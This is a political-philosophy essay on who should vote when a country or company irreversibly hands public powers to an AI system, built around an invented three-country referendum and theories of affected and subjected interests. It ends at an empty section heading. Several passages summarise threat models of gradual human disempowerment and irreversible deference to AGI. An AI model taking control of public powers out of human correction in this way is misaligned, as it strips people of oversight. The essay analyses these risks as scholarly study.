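# Who must consent when one country or company hands control to AI: the democratic boundary problem

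## The question, its terms and a worked case

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group that takes a collective decision, which political theorists call the demos. Most writers on democracy assume a demos already exists, usually the citizens of a state, and ask how its members should vote, debate or choose representatives. The boundary problem comes before those questions, and it matters in practice wherever one group decides and another has to live with the outcome. Handing public powers to an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be a decision of this kind. A country can do it by referendum and a company by board resolution, and either choice may affect outsiders, meaning people who had no vote in it, even if they live nearby.

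In an invented case, Country A has 10 million voters and holds a referendum on whether to hand its electricity grid, currency and border control to an AI system, with no way to take them back. 60% vote yes. Country B, which shares the grid and the currency, has 30 million voters. They are not asked, but 30% of them would favour the handover. Region C is further away, and its 60 million voters face only a small chance of a severe failure; 70% of them favour the plan. A runs its referendum well, with an honest campaign, a vote for every adult and an accurate count, so B has no grounds to complain of fraud. The decision is locally legitimate, meaning that the members of the deciding polity have good reason to accept the procedure that produced it.

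| Electorate | Voters | In favour | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 million | 6 million | 60% | passes |
| A and B | 40 million | 15 million | 37.5% | fails |
| A, B and C | 100 million | 57 million | 57% | passes |

Each person's vote, the ballot question and the simple-majority rule stay the same from row to row. Only the demos differs, and the choice of demos settles the result. Adding B defeats the plan and adding C revives it, so widening the electorate does not consistently favor one side. In the widest count, 42 million of the 57 million yes votes come from C, which has the least at risk, so a voter in B might reasonably feel no better off for being included. One could weight the votes by what each person stands to lose, or require a separate majority in each place, but somebody would first have to adopt either rule.

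### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

Real disputes raise the same problem. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Arrhenius discusses the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on it, while the British government spoke for the voters of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either boundary arbitrary, and both could be sincere democrats. Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges in which city residents could vote but suburban commuters could not. His closest parallel to country B is Denmark. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, within 40 kilometres of Copenhagen, and the Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site. The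 Danes had hardly any democratic influence over that choice, though they would arguably have carried most of the burden of a serious accident.

Frederick Whelan, the American political theorist who named the boundary problem in 1983, explained why a vote cannot settle who may vote. Suppose B demands a place in A's referendum, and the two countries agree to hold a preliminary ballot on whether the electorate should be A alone or A and B together. Someone must then decide who votes in the preliminary ballot. If only A's voters do, B has no say in whether it is included. If B's voters take part as well, they outnumber A's by three to one and can admit themselves. Another ballot to choose the electorate for the preliminary one would raise the same problem, and so would every ballot before that, without end. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, quotes Whelan's conclusion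 that the boundary is one collective matter that "cannot be decided democratically", because a method for group decisions presupposes the group. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had made much the same point in 1956 when he said that the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are.

Theorists disagree about how much the regress proves. The economist Joseph Schumpeter would let every people define itself, in which case A's referendum needs no further defence. Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy, thought this led to absurdities, since by Schumpeter's standard Britain was arguably already a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Yet Dahl agreed with Whelan that democratic ideas give no definitive answer about where the boundary should be.

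Arrhenius resists that conclusion by distinguishing democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal. People adopt a method to serve some further goal, such as welfare or liberty, and they can use that goal to work out which electorate serves it best. It is therefore no objection to the method that it cannot determine its own electorate. If democracy is itself an ideal, which Arrhenius takes to concern the fair distribution of power, it may imply who has a claim to share in that power. Song similarly argues that Whelan's circle is vicious only for someone who regards democracy as pure procedure. On her view, democracy also includes substantive values, above all political equality, and one can reason from those values to a boundary.

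The reply seems right as far as it goes. The regress rules out settling the boundary by vote, but not by argument. However, reasons can't be counted like votes to produce a decision, and Song and Arrhenius, both reasoning from democratic values, reach different boundaries. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that there is any general answer. On her account, democracy is a family of institutions that people have good reason to adopt in some circumstances, and the right distribution of decision-making power depends on the practice, the values behind it and what is feasible.

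The electorate is only one of the things in dispute. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* separates the constituency (who belongs to the deciding body) from the domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and the scope (which issues it may put on its agenda). The three counts in the table vary only the constituency. But A's ballot combines issues that may not belong together. Border control looks more like A's own affair than a grid that also supplies B's hospitals. B might therefore ask A to take the grid and the currency off the ballot. That would be a dispute about scope, and B could win it without voting.

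### What touches all

Lawyers had a similar rule long before democratic theorists did. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the maxim that what touches all must be approved by all to Roman private law in the code of the emperor Justinian. It first applied to guardianship. The German article *Quod omnes tangit debet ab omnibus approbari*, named after the Latin maxim, connects the maxim's rise with the organisation of corporate bodies in the High Middle Ages. Condorelli (2013), in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, follows it through papal decretals into public law, and to the legal rules at the end of the *Liber Sextus*, Pope Boniface VIII's collection of church law.

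Read literally, the maxim requires everyone to approve, which gives each person a veto, the power to stop the act. A's plan would then fail in A itself, where 4 million people voted no. Modern theorists mostly ask for a say, which is any share in deciding, and people who vote and lose have had one. Consent, by contrast, is agreement without which an act wrongs the person concerned. It can be morally necessary even when that person has no power to prevent the act. B, for example, might be unable to stop A but still able to complain that A acted without its consent.

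For all the age of the maxim, Dahl could write in 1970 that the question of who makes up the people was "almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers". Arrhenius checks the charge against two twentieth-century definitions of democracy and finds it fair. Schumpeter's definition turns on a competitive struggle for the people's vote, with nothing about who the people are. The Danish jurist Alf Ross treated the share of the people allowed to vote as one measure of how democratic a state is, which again takes the people for granted. The literature has grown a good deal since, and Valentini sorts its main answers into three principles:

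- Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
- Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a decision rules, by coercion or by commands that claim authority, should have a say in it.
- Under the affinity principle, people who share a nationality, culture or society should decide together.

The all-affected principle gives B a say in the decision, and C too if a small chance of severe harm is enough to make someone affected. Under the all-subjected principle, B's say depends on whether an AI system that runs B's power supply and money thereby rules B's people. The affinity principle most naturally leaves the decision with A, unless A and B have grown into one society. Each principle has serious arguments for it, and none simply reproduces the electorate that A used by default.

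On some readings, the same question applies to companies. Dahl said that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He wrote only of governments, but Fung and Gray report in *The All-Affected Principle* that most contributors to their volume extend the idea to companies, associations and even single individuals. They begin with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. No government stops him, and foreigners have no vote. When a company's board hands a widely used service over to an AI system, the demos is even smaller than A's, and the outsiders may include most of the company's own customers.

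### Binding, permitting and affecting

"A decides for B" can mean several things, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. A vote binds outsiders if it creates duties for them. It permits an act against them if it stops that act from being wrong, so they lose a complaint they would otherwise have had. It may also merely affect them, by changing how their lives go.

All of these could arise in the worked case. If the AI system orders engineers in B to cut their load on the grid, and A holds that they must obey because A's voters put the system in charge, A is treating its vote as binding on B. If the system cuts off a city in B to protect the rest of the network, and A answers that the referendum authorised it, A is treating the vote as permission. If electricity in B simply becomes more expensive, the vote has affected B. Whether a vote affects outsiders is an empirical question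 about the grid, prices and probabilities, but whether it binds them or permits harm to them is a moral question that the size of A's majority cannot settle.

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) gives an example in which a vote is meant to permit an injury to outsiders without imposing any duty on them. The United States plans an atmospheric nuclear test and can hold it over Nevada, where the fallout will harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry it only to Mexicans. In a referendum, American citizens choose the border by a vast majority. If the right demos is the population of the existing state, there is nothing undemocratic about this result. Most readers will think something has gone wrong, but the example does not show whether the fault lies in the missing Mexican votes or in the injury itself, which might be wrong however many Mexicans had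 voted.

Letting outsiders vote does not automatically bind them either. Valentini describes a neighbourhood that holds a referendum on a scheme to beautify its streets. One resident takes no interest and does not use his vote, and the majority chooses an expensive scheme. Valentini says that intuitively he need not pay, so the offer of a vote is not enough to create the obligation. In the widest of the three counts, 21 million people in B oppose the handover and lose. They have had a say, but that does not settle whether they now owe the AI system obedience, or have given up their complaint if it harms them.

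A decision can also affect people in a way that goes beyond its good and bad outcomes. Warren observes that people in one polity can experience another polity's democratic decision as domination. Domination here means exposure to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot control, whether or not it interferes. Even if the AI system ran the grid faultlessly for thirty years, people in B would have spent those years depending on a power they could not instruct or dismiss.

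### Delegating a task and ceding control

Governments often delegate tasks to agencies, contractors and software. A ministry that lets a program balance supply and demand on the grid has delegated a task, because officials still set the program's aims, check its work and can replace it. Ceding control means giving an AI system the power to decide public matters on terms that make it hard or impossible to take that power back. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the task. An AI system that ran A's entire grid would still be a delegate if A could end the contract next year. A would be ceding control if it let a system set even a single interest rate under an arrangement nobody could undo.

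The boundary problem is more serious for ceding control than for delegating it, because ceding removes the usual ways to correct a badly drawn boundary. If A delegates and the results are poor, its voters can elect a government that ends the arrangement, and B's government can press A's to change it. After a true handover, A's government cannot grant what B asks even if it wants to. Someone in A who turns eighteen the year after the referendum had no vote and cannot reverse the result, much like a citizen of B. Arrhenius sets aside the claims of minors and future generations as a related boundary problem, but those claims are hard to exclude when no later electorate can revisit the decision.

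Control can also pass to AI without any vote on whether to cede it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose its influence over states, economies and cultures through many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. They observe that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. As AI systems take over these roles, states need their citizens less and have less reason to heed what they want. The nearest existing comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue and so can neglect its taxpayers. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Competition drives the process because countries that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that do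 not, and the result could be effectively irreversible. This mechanism is hypothetical, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines this scenario and a similar one, objects to the account of how gradual change would lead to catastrophe. But if even part of the mechanism is real, a series of delegations can add up to ceding control, even if each is revocable on paper.

The worked case is simpler than real life because A's voters face one question on one day, so it is clear which decision B is asking to join. If A hands over control gradually, there may be no single decision to join. A procurement contract, a software upgrade and a cut in the number of human inspectors would each look like A's internal business, and B could hardly demand a vote on every one. B might also feel it had to copy A to keep up. Its own later handover would formally be a free choice, but A's decision,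 in which B had no part, would have strongly influenced it.

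## Theoretical arguments from who is affected

Robert Dahl gave the all-affected principle its standard modern wording in *After the Revolution?* (1970) and thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. But within a few pages he admitted that it had very likely opened Pandora's box. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in United States elections because American politics was bound to have profound consequences for his country. Dahl told readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd. The political philosopher Robert Goodin quotes these remarks in his contribution to *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) and thinks the implication troubled Dahl, however compelling its logic.

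Arrhenius illustrates the principle's appeal with a school board in Waco, Texas. The board's curriculum doesn't affect Icelanders, but its teachers' hair spray does if it destroys the ozone layer. B can make the same argument about control of a grid that powers its hospitals, though not about how A teaches history.

### Why the principle keeps widening

The obvious reading of the all-affected principle gives a say to the people whom a decision actually affects. Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this reading is incoherent. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the argument using a choice between two options, such as accepting a project or doing nothing. Each option would affect a different group, so nobody knows which group is actually affected until the decision is made. But the decision may well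 depend on which group takes part, so the rule can't be used to identify the voters until the result is known.

In the worked case, the result of each vote changes who should have voted. If A votes alone, the plan passes and the AI system takes over a grid that B depends on, so B should have voted. If B votes too, support falls to 37.5% and the plan fails. Nothing then changes in B, so B had no claim to vote. A goes back to voting alone, and the plan passes again. Adding C produces a majority of 57%, but C belonged in the electorate only if the severe failure eventually happens, which nobody can know when the vote is held.

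The ballot question raises the same problem. If A had asked only about border control, B's electricity would not have been at stake. Whoever writes the question helps determine whom the vote affects, so the people it might affect also have an interest in how the question is written.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, whatever the outcome. This avoids the circularity, because the list of possible outcomes does not depend on who votes. It also includes a great many people. Money or time spent on one purpose could have been spent on another, so anyone who would have gained from the other use has an interest in the choice. A government that can propose anything can also propose something that would affect anyone. Goodin accepted this, writing that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere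 in ...".

Goodin did not think a worldwide vote for everyone affected was feasible, and asked which workable arrangements would come closest. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) acknowledges that most people find such a vote wildly unrealistic. He points out that the Reform Acts, which widened the British electorate, came very late in Britain's path to democracy. Limits on arbitrary rule and wider accountability came earlier, and he expects global democracy to begin with them too.

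Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the purpose of the principle. Theorists adopted the principle as a way to draw boundaries, and this version draws none. It doesn't help with second-best solutions either. If the whole world cannot decide something, it does not follow that the largest group that can decide should do so. The worked case supports his point, because a group closer to the ideal electorate in membership can be further from it in outcome. Suppose the ideal electorate is A, B and C together, which would pass the plan, but C cannot take part. A and B together would reject the plan, while A alone would pass it.

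### B and C under the different readings

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, distinguish between interests that a decision actually, probably and possibly affects. "Probably" can refer to likelihood alone or also take account of how bad the effect would be.

| Reading | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually affected | depends on the result | only if the failure happens | no stable answer |
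| Probably affected, by likelihood alone | in | out | fails with 37.5% |
| Probably affected, by likelihood and severity | in | in | passes with 57% |
| Possibly affected | in | in | unknown, since everyone else is in too |

Under the probable reading, the result of the referendum can depend on whether "probably" refers to likelihood alone or also takes severity into account. This reading seems a sensible compromise, and Lagerspetz's own wording of the principle covers people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly. B qualifies easily, because some effect on its power supply and money is close to certain. On likelihood alone, C does not qualify. But suppose the severe failure has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would kill one in ten of C's voters. Each voter in C then faces a one in ten thousand chance of death, which nobody would call probable. Across 60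 million voters, that is still 6,000 expected deaths, and it would be odd to exclude C while including people in B who expect only a higher electricity bill. If severity counts, C is included and the plan passes.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, rejects both the actual and the possible versions of the principle. He would include everyone who bears the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. A's authority and capacity can be known before anyone votes, so this version avoids the circularity. Because both are limited, it would probably exclude most of the world. It would include B, and also C if A's engineers can foresee the failure.

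Oddly, this version implies that once A has permanently handed over its grid, both B and A's own voters lose their claim to share in decisions about it, because A can no longer make those decisions. The referendum would be the last decision about the grid in which the principle could give any of them a say.

Goodin saw no harm in admitting people with nothing at stake. He argued that if they vote only on their interests and have none, they will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. In the worked case, C would then split 30 million to 30 million and the plan would fail with 45%, as it does when C doesn't vote. Lagerspetz objects that real voters also act on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices and opinions about how other people should live. C actually casts 24 million more yes votes than no votes, twice B's net opposition of 12 million, so it reverses the result.

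### Living nearby

A's voters might defend their electorate more simply by saying that people who live near one another should decide together. Goodin considers this defence in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024), and agrees that it was once respectable. People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, on a wider range of matters, more deeply and with more certainty, which gives them a stake in one another's conduct. It also makes standing rules less work than bargaining with each neighbour whenever a dispute arises.

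But on his account nearness was only a stand-in for those features of people's dealings, and the two don't always go together. Grown children who live abroad may matter far more to someone than the people next door. Goodin imagines a closed country, something like Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, where nothing the government does affects outsiders and nothing outsiders do affects it. There, an electorate of everyone living in the territory would contain the same people as an electorate of everyone the government's decisions affect, or of everyone subject to its laws. Trade, war and laws that reach across borders have made such countries rare. He concludes that the reasons that once justified voting with neighbours now justify voting with some people who live far away.

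By this measure, B has a strong claim. Its dealings with A over power and money are constant, certain and deep, though they cover only part of life. C's dealings with A are rare and uncertain, and would become deep only in a disaster. Goodin suggests that outsiders affected by only some laws could vote on just those laws, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government. B would then have a vote on the grid and the currency, but perhaps not on A's borders. Goodin doesn't say how often or how deeply people must deal with one another to qualify, so it is unclear whether C does.

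### Decisions about AI that affect everyone

Several writers on AI start from the claim that the technology affects everybody. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, apply this claim to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They argue that building AGI is a choice and will affect all of us profoundly, yet a few people at even fewer companies are making that choice. They call this "self-evidently undemocratic". A board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life the technology would change, even at a well-intentioned company.

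They therefore ask for a "democratic greenlight" before anyone builds AGI, and think adding safety rules to a project the public never approved is not enough. They also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public how its system should behave still chooses which questions to ask, and the people who invested billions will ultimately set its agenda. The agenda problem in Goodin's argument therefore also arises inside a company.

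Lazar and Pascal also worry about ceding control. If AGI governed better than people do, institutions from clubs to public agencies would be tempted to let it enforce their rules, then write them, and finally set their priorities. In *AGI and Democracy*, another version of the essay, they say this deference might be irreversible. Their argument shows that a company's board is too small an electorate, but not which electorate would be large enough. They appeal to "democratic publics" and to "We, the People", a phrase from the US Constitution. If Americans voted for AGI, most of the "all of us" it would affect would still have had no vote.

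The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that governments should block the development of AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while leaving room for humanity to change its mind later. He writes that the irreversible decision to develop them should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole", and he makes any later step depend on strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue". A decision by humanity as a whole would give everyone a say but would not require each person's consent, so a global majority could still hand over control against the wishes of a very large minority.

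*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) has a related difficulty. It holds that humanity itself must choose the goals of any AI system that affects all humans, and it takes the will of humanity to be the future that people want enough to act on. It also assumes that humanity should keep and expand its power to shape its future. These two positions conflict if people want to give up some of that power, as 57% of the widest electorate do in the worked case.

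Erman and Furendal (2025) are more guarded in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They say that because AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control, but that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. Their caution seems justified, because AI as a whole can affect everyone without every decision about AI doing so. Somebody on another continent may have a large stake in whether anyone builds superintelligence but no stake in who balances the load on A's grid. Anyone arguing for a global say in a particular decision therefore has to show that the decision itself has global effects.

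### Rejected suitors and job applicants

Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, thought that being strongly affected by a decision was not enough to earn a person a say in it. For example, if several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else, the choice will affect them deeply, perhaps more than most laws will, but they have no right to vote on it. Similarly, an applicant whom a firm turns down may lose her best chance of a career, but nobody thinks she should sit on the panel that chooses between her and her rival.

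The usual reply is that rights limit what may be put to a vote. Whom to marry is for the couple to decide, so the question of who should vote on it does not arise. Warren, drawing on Valentini, adds that this limit follows from the reason for valuing democracy, which is that it protects people's power to direct and develop their own lives. A vote that imposed a spouse on someone would defeat that purpose. He would therefore restrict the all-affected principle to essential interests of this kind. Goodin's 2024 chapter likewise leaves the private sphere to a separate principle of limited government, which determines what voters may decide, and uses the all-affected principle to determine who votes.

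This answers Nozick, but it makes B's claim harder to establish. If rights settle which choices are open to a vote, B must show both that A's choice affects it and that A has no right to make that choice alone, which is the point the two countries disagree about. A could say that the way it governs itself is as much its own business as a marriage is a couple's. That is at least arguable for border control. It is much less plausible for the grid, because B's people are already part of the arrangement that A wants to hand over, and their hospitals and savings are among their most essential interests.

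The applicant's case also shows that someone without a vote may still have claims. She can expect the firm to read her application and not to reject her for her race. Similarly, B might be entitled to information, a hearing and some protection from harm, even without a right to vote.

### Weighing interests without sharing votes

Perhaps, then, A must take B's interests into account but need not let B decide anything. Some versions of the principle allow this. Among those that Arrhenius collects in Bowman's volume, one gives affected people a vote, another a voice, and his own gives them influence in some sense and to varying degrees. Warren lists protest, legal standing, advocacy groups and the chance to leave as forms of influence besides voting. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in rational discussion. That test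 is hypothetical, as Lagerspetz points out, so A could apply it conscientiously without consulting anyone in B.

This view has some merit. Giving B's 30 million people a vote would let them outvote A three to one on every shared question, including those where A had more to lose. A careful government in A might also protect B better than B's distracted voters would. Parents often weigh their children's interests without giving them votes.

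The difficulty is that A may misjudge the effects on B. Suppose A's ministers expect the handover to raise electricity prices in B by 5% and judge that acceptable, but prices rise by 50%. B could not correct the estimate and cannot dismiss the people who made it. If the handover is permanent, A's ministers cannot try again with better figures either. The AI system now decides how much weight B's interests get, and nothing obliges it to count them as A's ministers did. The case for considering B's interests without requiring its consent therefore seems weakest when the decision is irreversible.

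### Outsiders who want A to go ahead

A's refusal to cede control would also affect outsiders. In Lagerspetz's example, one group has a stake in the project and another in its rejection, and he thinks it plausible that both should take part whichever way the decision goes. Applying this to A's referendum is an inference, not his own claim, but the principle seems to require it. Suppose the AI system would prevent blackouts in B and make A's exports cheaper in C. If A votes no, the 9 million voters in B and 42 million in C who favour the handover miss out on something they wanted.

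A defender of the principle can accept that these people deserve a say, since the same ballot settles both possibilities. The result is harder to accept, because those 51 million outsiders are a majority of the widest electorate. Even if every voter in A opposed the plan, it would pass with 51%, and outsiders would have put A's grid, currency and borders under an AI system. If some people invoke the all-affected principle to restrain AI, others will probably invoke it to speed AI up.

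Lagerspetz says in passing that only harms can create a right to take part. If so, people who would lose by the handover have a claim, but people who would merely miss a benefit do not. Whether something counts as a harm or a missed benefit, however, depends on the starting point. If A's old grid is decaying and will soon leave B's hospitals without power, a vote to keep the grid unchanged also looks like a harm.

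The marriage case suggests a better answer. Each rejected suitor is worse off for the refusal, but nobody thinks this entitles him to overrule it. Similarly, A's people may have a right not to live under an AI system, even if outsiders would benefit if they did. That right would protect A from having a handover forced on it, but would not entitle A to force one on B.

Refusal also has the advantage that A can reconsider it. An outsider who loses by a no vote can make her case again next year, an option that someone harmed by a permanent handover would not have. Aguirre argues similarly for delay, seeing an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", because people can build the technology once it is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. He concedes that cures for disease would take longer to arrive and that this is a real downside. But for a patient who dies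 in the meantime, the refusal is as final as any handover. The permanence of a handover may be a reason to give its dangers more weight, but it is no reason to deny that patient a say. Aguirre's example of a pause starts with a request from the executive branch of the United States, followed by talks with other countries. Most of the people the pause would affect, for better or worse, would have no part in that first decision either.

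### People who are not born yet

Future people seem to be the clearest example of people who cannot vote on decisions that affect them. This threatens the all-affected principle, because it would require giving votes to the unborn, which is impossible. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), Tännsjö defends the principle by denying that political decisions affect distant generations at all.

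Tännsjö's argument relies on the non-identity problem. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to develop the problem, thought it plausible that after three centuries nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. If someone owes her existence to a policy and her life is worth living, she cannot say that the policy made her worse off. Tännsjö applies this even to careless disposal of nuclear waste, which he thinks is wrong, but not because it wrongs any particular future person. He allows that an individual can harm a distant stranger, for instance by hiding a can of poisoned food that somebody finds generations later. But he says political decisions of any significant size are different because they change who will exist.

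He also does not think reserved seats for future generations would solve the problem, because the people represented could never hold their representatives to account. He thinks present voters should instead treat the distant future as a moral question and try to find the right answer. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, provided its members are on average more likely to be right than wrong. That condition may not hold for a permanent handover to AI, because nobody has experience of such a decision and there is little evidence that voters would do better than chance. If they did worse, a larger electorate would be more likely to make the wrong choice, and no later electorate could correct it.

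Arrhenius takes the opposite view and looks for a way to represent future people. In his paper in Bowman's volume, he gives each possible future person an imaginary guardian angel, who votes purely in that person's interest and whose vote is weighted in proportion to what the person has at stake. The outcome depends on the old question of whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, each angel votes for its person to exist with a life worth living, and adding up the weighted votes ranks the options by total welfare. An option with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can then win against one with a smaller and much happier population. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

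If existing cannot be better for someone than never existing, people who would exist under only one option have nothing at stake, and the angels who represent them are indifferent. The decision then falls to people who will exist either way, most of whom are already alive. Representing the unborn therefore either lets them outweigh the living or, for the distant future, changes almost nothing. Arrhenius's scheme is deliberately ideal, and he notes that the unborn outweighing the living could be a reason to reject this kind of representation.

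These arguments concern people born generations from now and leave out children who are already alive. If 150,000 people in A turn eighteen every year, about 2.7 million children are alive on the day of the referendum, which is more than the 2 million votes by which the plan passed. The non-identity problem gives no reason to discount these children, because they exist however the vote goes. A's usual reason for leaving children out no longer holds either, because they could not reverse the handover as adults.

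The same applies, in a weaker form, to people not yet conceived. Each generation normally passes on the power to govern the country, whether it leaves the country better or worse. An irreversible transfer withholds that power, however well the AI system manages everything else. A woman born in A two centuries from now may owe her existence to the handover, and if Tännsjö is right, she cannot say it made her worse off. She can still object that the system rules her and that nobody in her lifetime has had a vote on it.

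## Theoretical arguments from who is ruled

Some theorists think that only people ruled by a decision have a claim to vote on it, however many others it helps or harms. This view, the all-subjected principle, appeals partly on practical grounds, because a state's laws seem to apply to a fairly definite set of people, most of whom can already vote, whereas the all-affected principle threatened to give everyone a vote on everything. The all-subjected principle also avoids the circularity that Goodin found in the obvious reading of the all-affected principle. In Bowman's volume, Goodin and Arrhenius word it so that everyone who would be subject to a law if it passed gets a vote, and people can usually work out who that is from the law's text before anyone votes.

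Valentini distinguishes two accounts of what it takes to rule people. On the first, you rule people by coercing them, which means forcing them to act in certain ways by threatening sanctions. On the second, you rule them by giving them commands and claiming the authority to do so. Inside a state the two mostly occur together, because police and courts enforce the law's commands. Across a border, one can occur without the other.

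### Borders that coerce foreigners

Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, applied the first answer to immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008). He argued that a democratic state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, through a process in which they can take part. Border controls coerce foreigners, since guards turn people back by force and states threaten to detain or deport anyone who enters without permission. He concluded that a state may not decide how to control its borders without giving foreigners a part in the decision. He included people who have no plans to travel, because a threat subjects a person's will to somebody else's whether or not she wanted to do the forbidden thing.

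David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that Abizadeh had confused coercion with prevention. Coercion forces someone to do a particular thing, while prevention stops her from doing one thing but leaves her free to choose among others. A guard who turns a traveller away from A prevents her from entering, but she can still stay at home or try another country. On Miller's view, the guard may owe her a justification, especially if her remaining choices are poor, but not a vote.

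The distinction between prevention and coercion is real, but it doesn't seem strong enough to settle who votes. Much of criminal law also works by prevention. The law against burglary leaves citizens free to do thousands of other things, yet few people would say it doesn't coerce them. If prevention is never coercion, much of what A does to its own citizens isn't coercion either, which weakens the principle's case for giving even them a vote. Prevention also leaves some people with less choice than others. If a family in B can escape a flood only by going through A, stopping them at the border amounts to forcing them to stay. Abizadeh seems right that border control coerces at least some foreigners, but that alone doesn't show that all foreigners should have a vote.

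### Rules that claim authority

Ludvig Beckman, a Swedish political theorist, rejects coercion as the test. In Bowman's volume he uses the old example of a highway robber, who coerces his victims but does not make law for them, because his order doesn't cover future situations the way a rule does. Law can also exist without coercion. Members of a parliament have a legal duty to follow its procedures, but typically nobody prosecutes them if they don't.

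Beckman takes law to be rules of conduct within a system that also has rules for making, changing and abolishing its rules, and a body with the authority to settle what they require. States have such systems, but so do trade unions, universities, companies and perhaps pirate crews. He therefore applies the all-subjected principle to all of them, as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. A company's employees plainly live under its rules. Its customers may as well, if its terms of use tell them what they may do and its staff settle disputes about those terms. If so, a board that hands a service over to an AI system would be choosing a ruler for people who had no part in the choice.

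The principle does not cover habits and customs. In Beckman's example, guests at a dinner party follow different rules of etiquette. Nobody decided those rules, so the guests cannot complain of being excluded from the decision. If they agree on a procedure for choosing common rules and on someone to interpret them, the principle begins to apply. In a gradual handover, if A's ministers fall into the habit of doing whatever an AI system recommends, there may be no rule requiring them to, and so no decision in which B, or A's own voters, could claim a right to take part.

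Beckman's account has another awkward consequence for AI. If the system sends B's engineers a series of orders that rest on no published rules and that nobody can interpret, then by his standard the orders are closer to the robber's demands than to law. The engineers would therefore have a stronger claim to a vote if the system followed settled rules than if it gave orders arbitrarily, which seems backwards.

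The German-based philosopher Vuko Andrić takes a different route and tries to derive the all-subjected principle from the meaning of the word "democracy". His argument starts from the commonplace that democracy is self-government, and runs roughly as follows:

1. A group should be entitled to govern certain people exactly when the group and those people are the same individuals.
2. In a democracy, governing people takes the form of making democratic decisions over them.
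3. So a group should be entitled to make a democratic decision over certain people exactly when the two have the same members.
4. Democratic decision-making gives every member of the deciding group an equal right to take part.
5. So a person should be entitled to take part in a decision exactly when the group makes it over her.

The argument's last step depends on what it means to decide "over" someone. If it means binding or coercing her, the last step is the all-subjected principle, and if it means affecting her interests, it is the all-affected principle. Andrić prefers the first reading because it is natural to say that a government governs the people it binds, and strained to say that it governs everyone whose interests it affects. If he is right, someone who rejects the all-subjected principle may still favour something valuable, but not quite democracy.

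Even so, this argument supports B less than it may seem to. If A governs people in B, the rulers and the ruled are not the same people. A could fix this by giving B's people votes or by no longer governing them. The familiar idea of self-government doesn't favour giving them votes, and B may well prefer that A stop governing them.

Andrić also accepts that if A's voters decide to wage war on B, or to build heavy industry where the wind will carry the smoke into B's cities, they are not governing B's people, so B has no claim to a vote. He thinks such decisions are wrong for other reasons. He argues that if B did have votes but was so small that it lost, the war would still be wrong, so B's exclusion cannot be what makes it wrong.

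We can apply his test to the worked case by shrinking B to 3 million voters, with 30% still in favour. A and B together would then pass the handover with 6.9 million votes out of 13 million, or 53%. Andrić is right that B's having voted would hardly excuse the AI system if it later cut off B's hospitals to save money. But an act can be wrong for two reasons at once. The fact that this injury would still be wrong if B had voted does not show that denying B a vote wasn't also wrong. At B's real size, its votes would have stopped the plan before it injured anyone.

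### Laws that reach foreigners abroad

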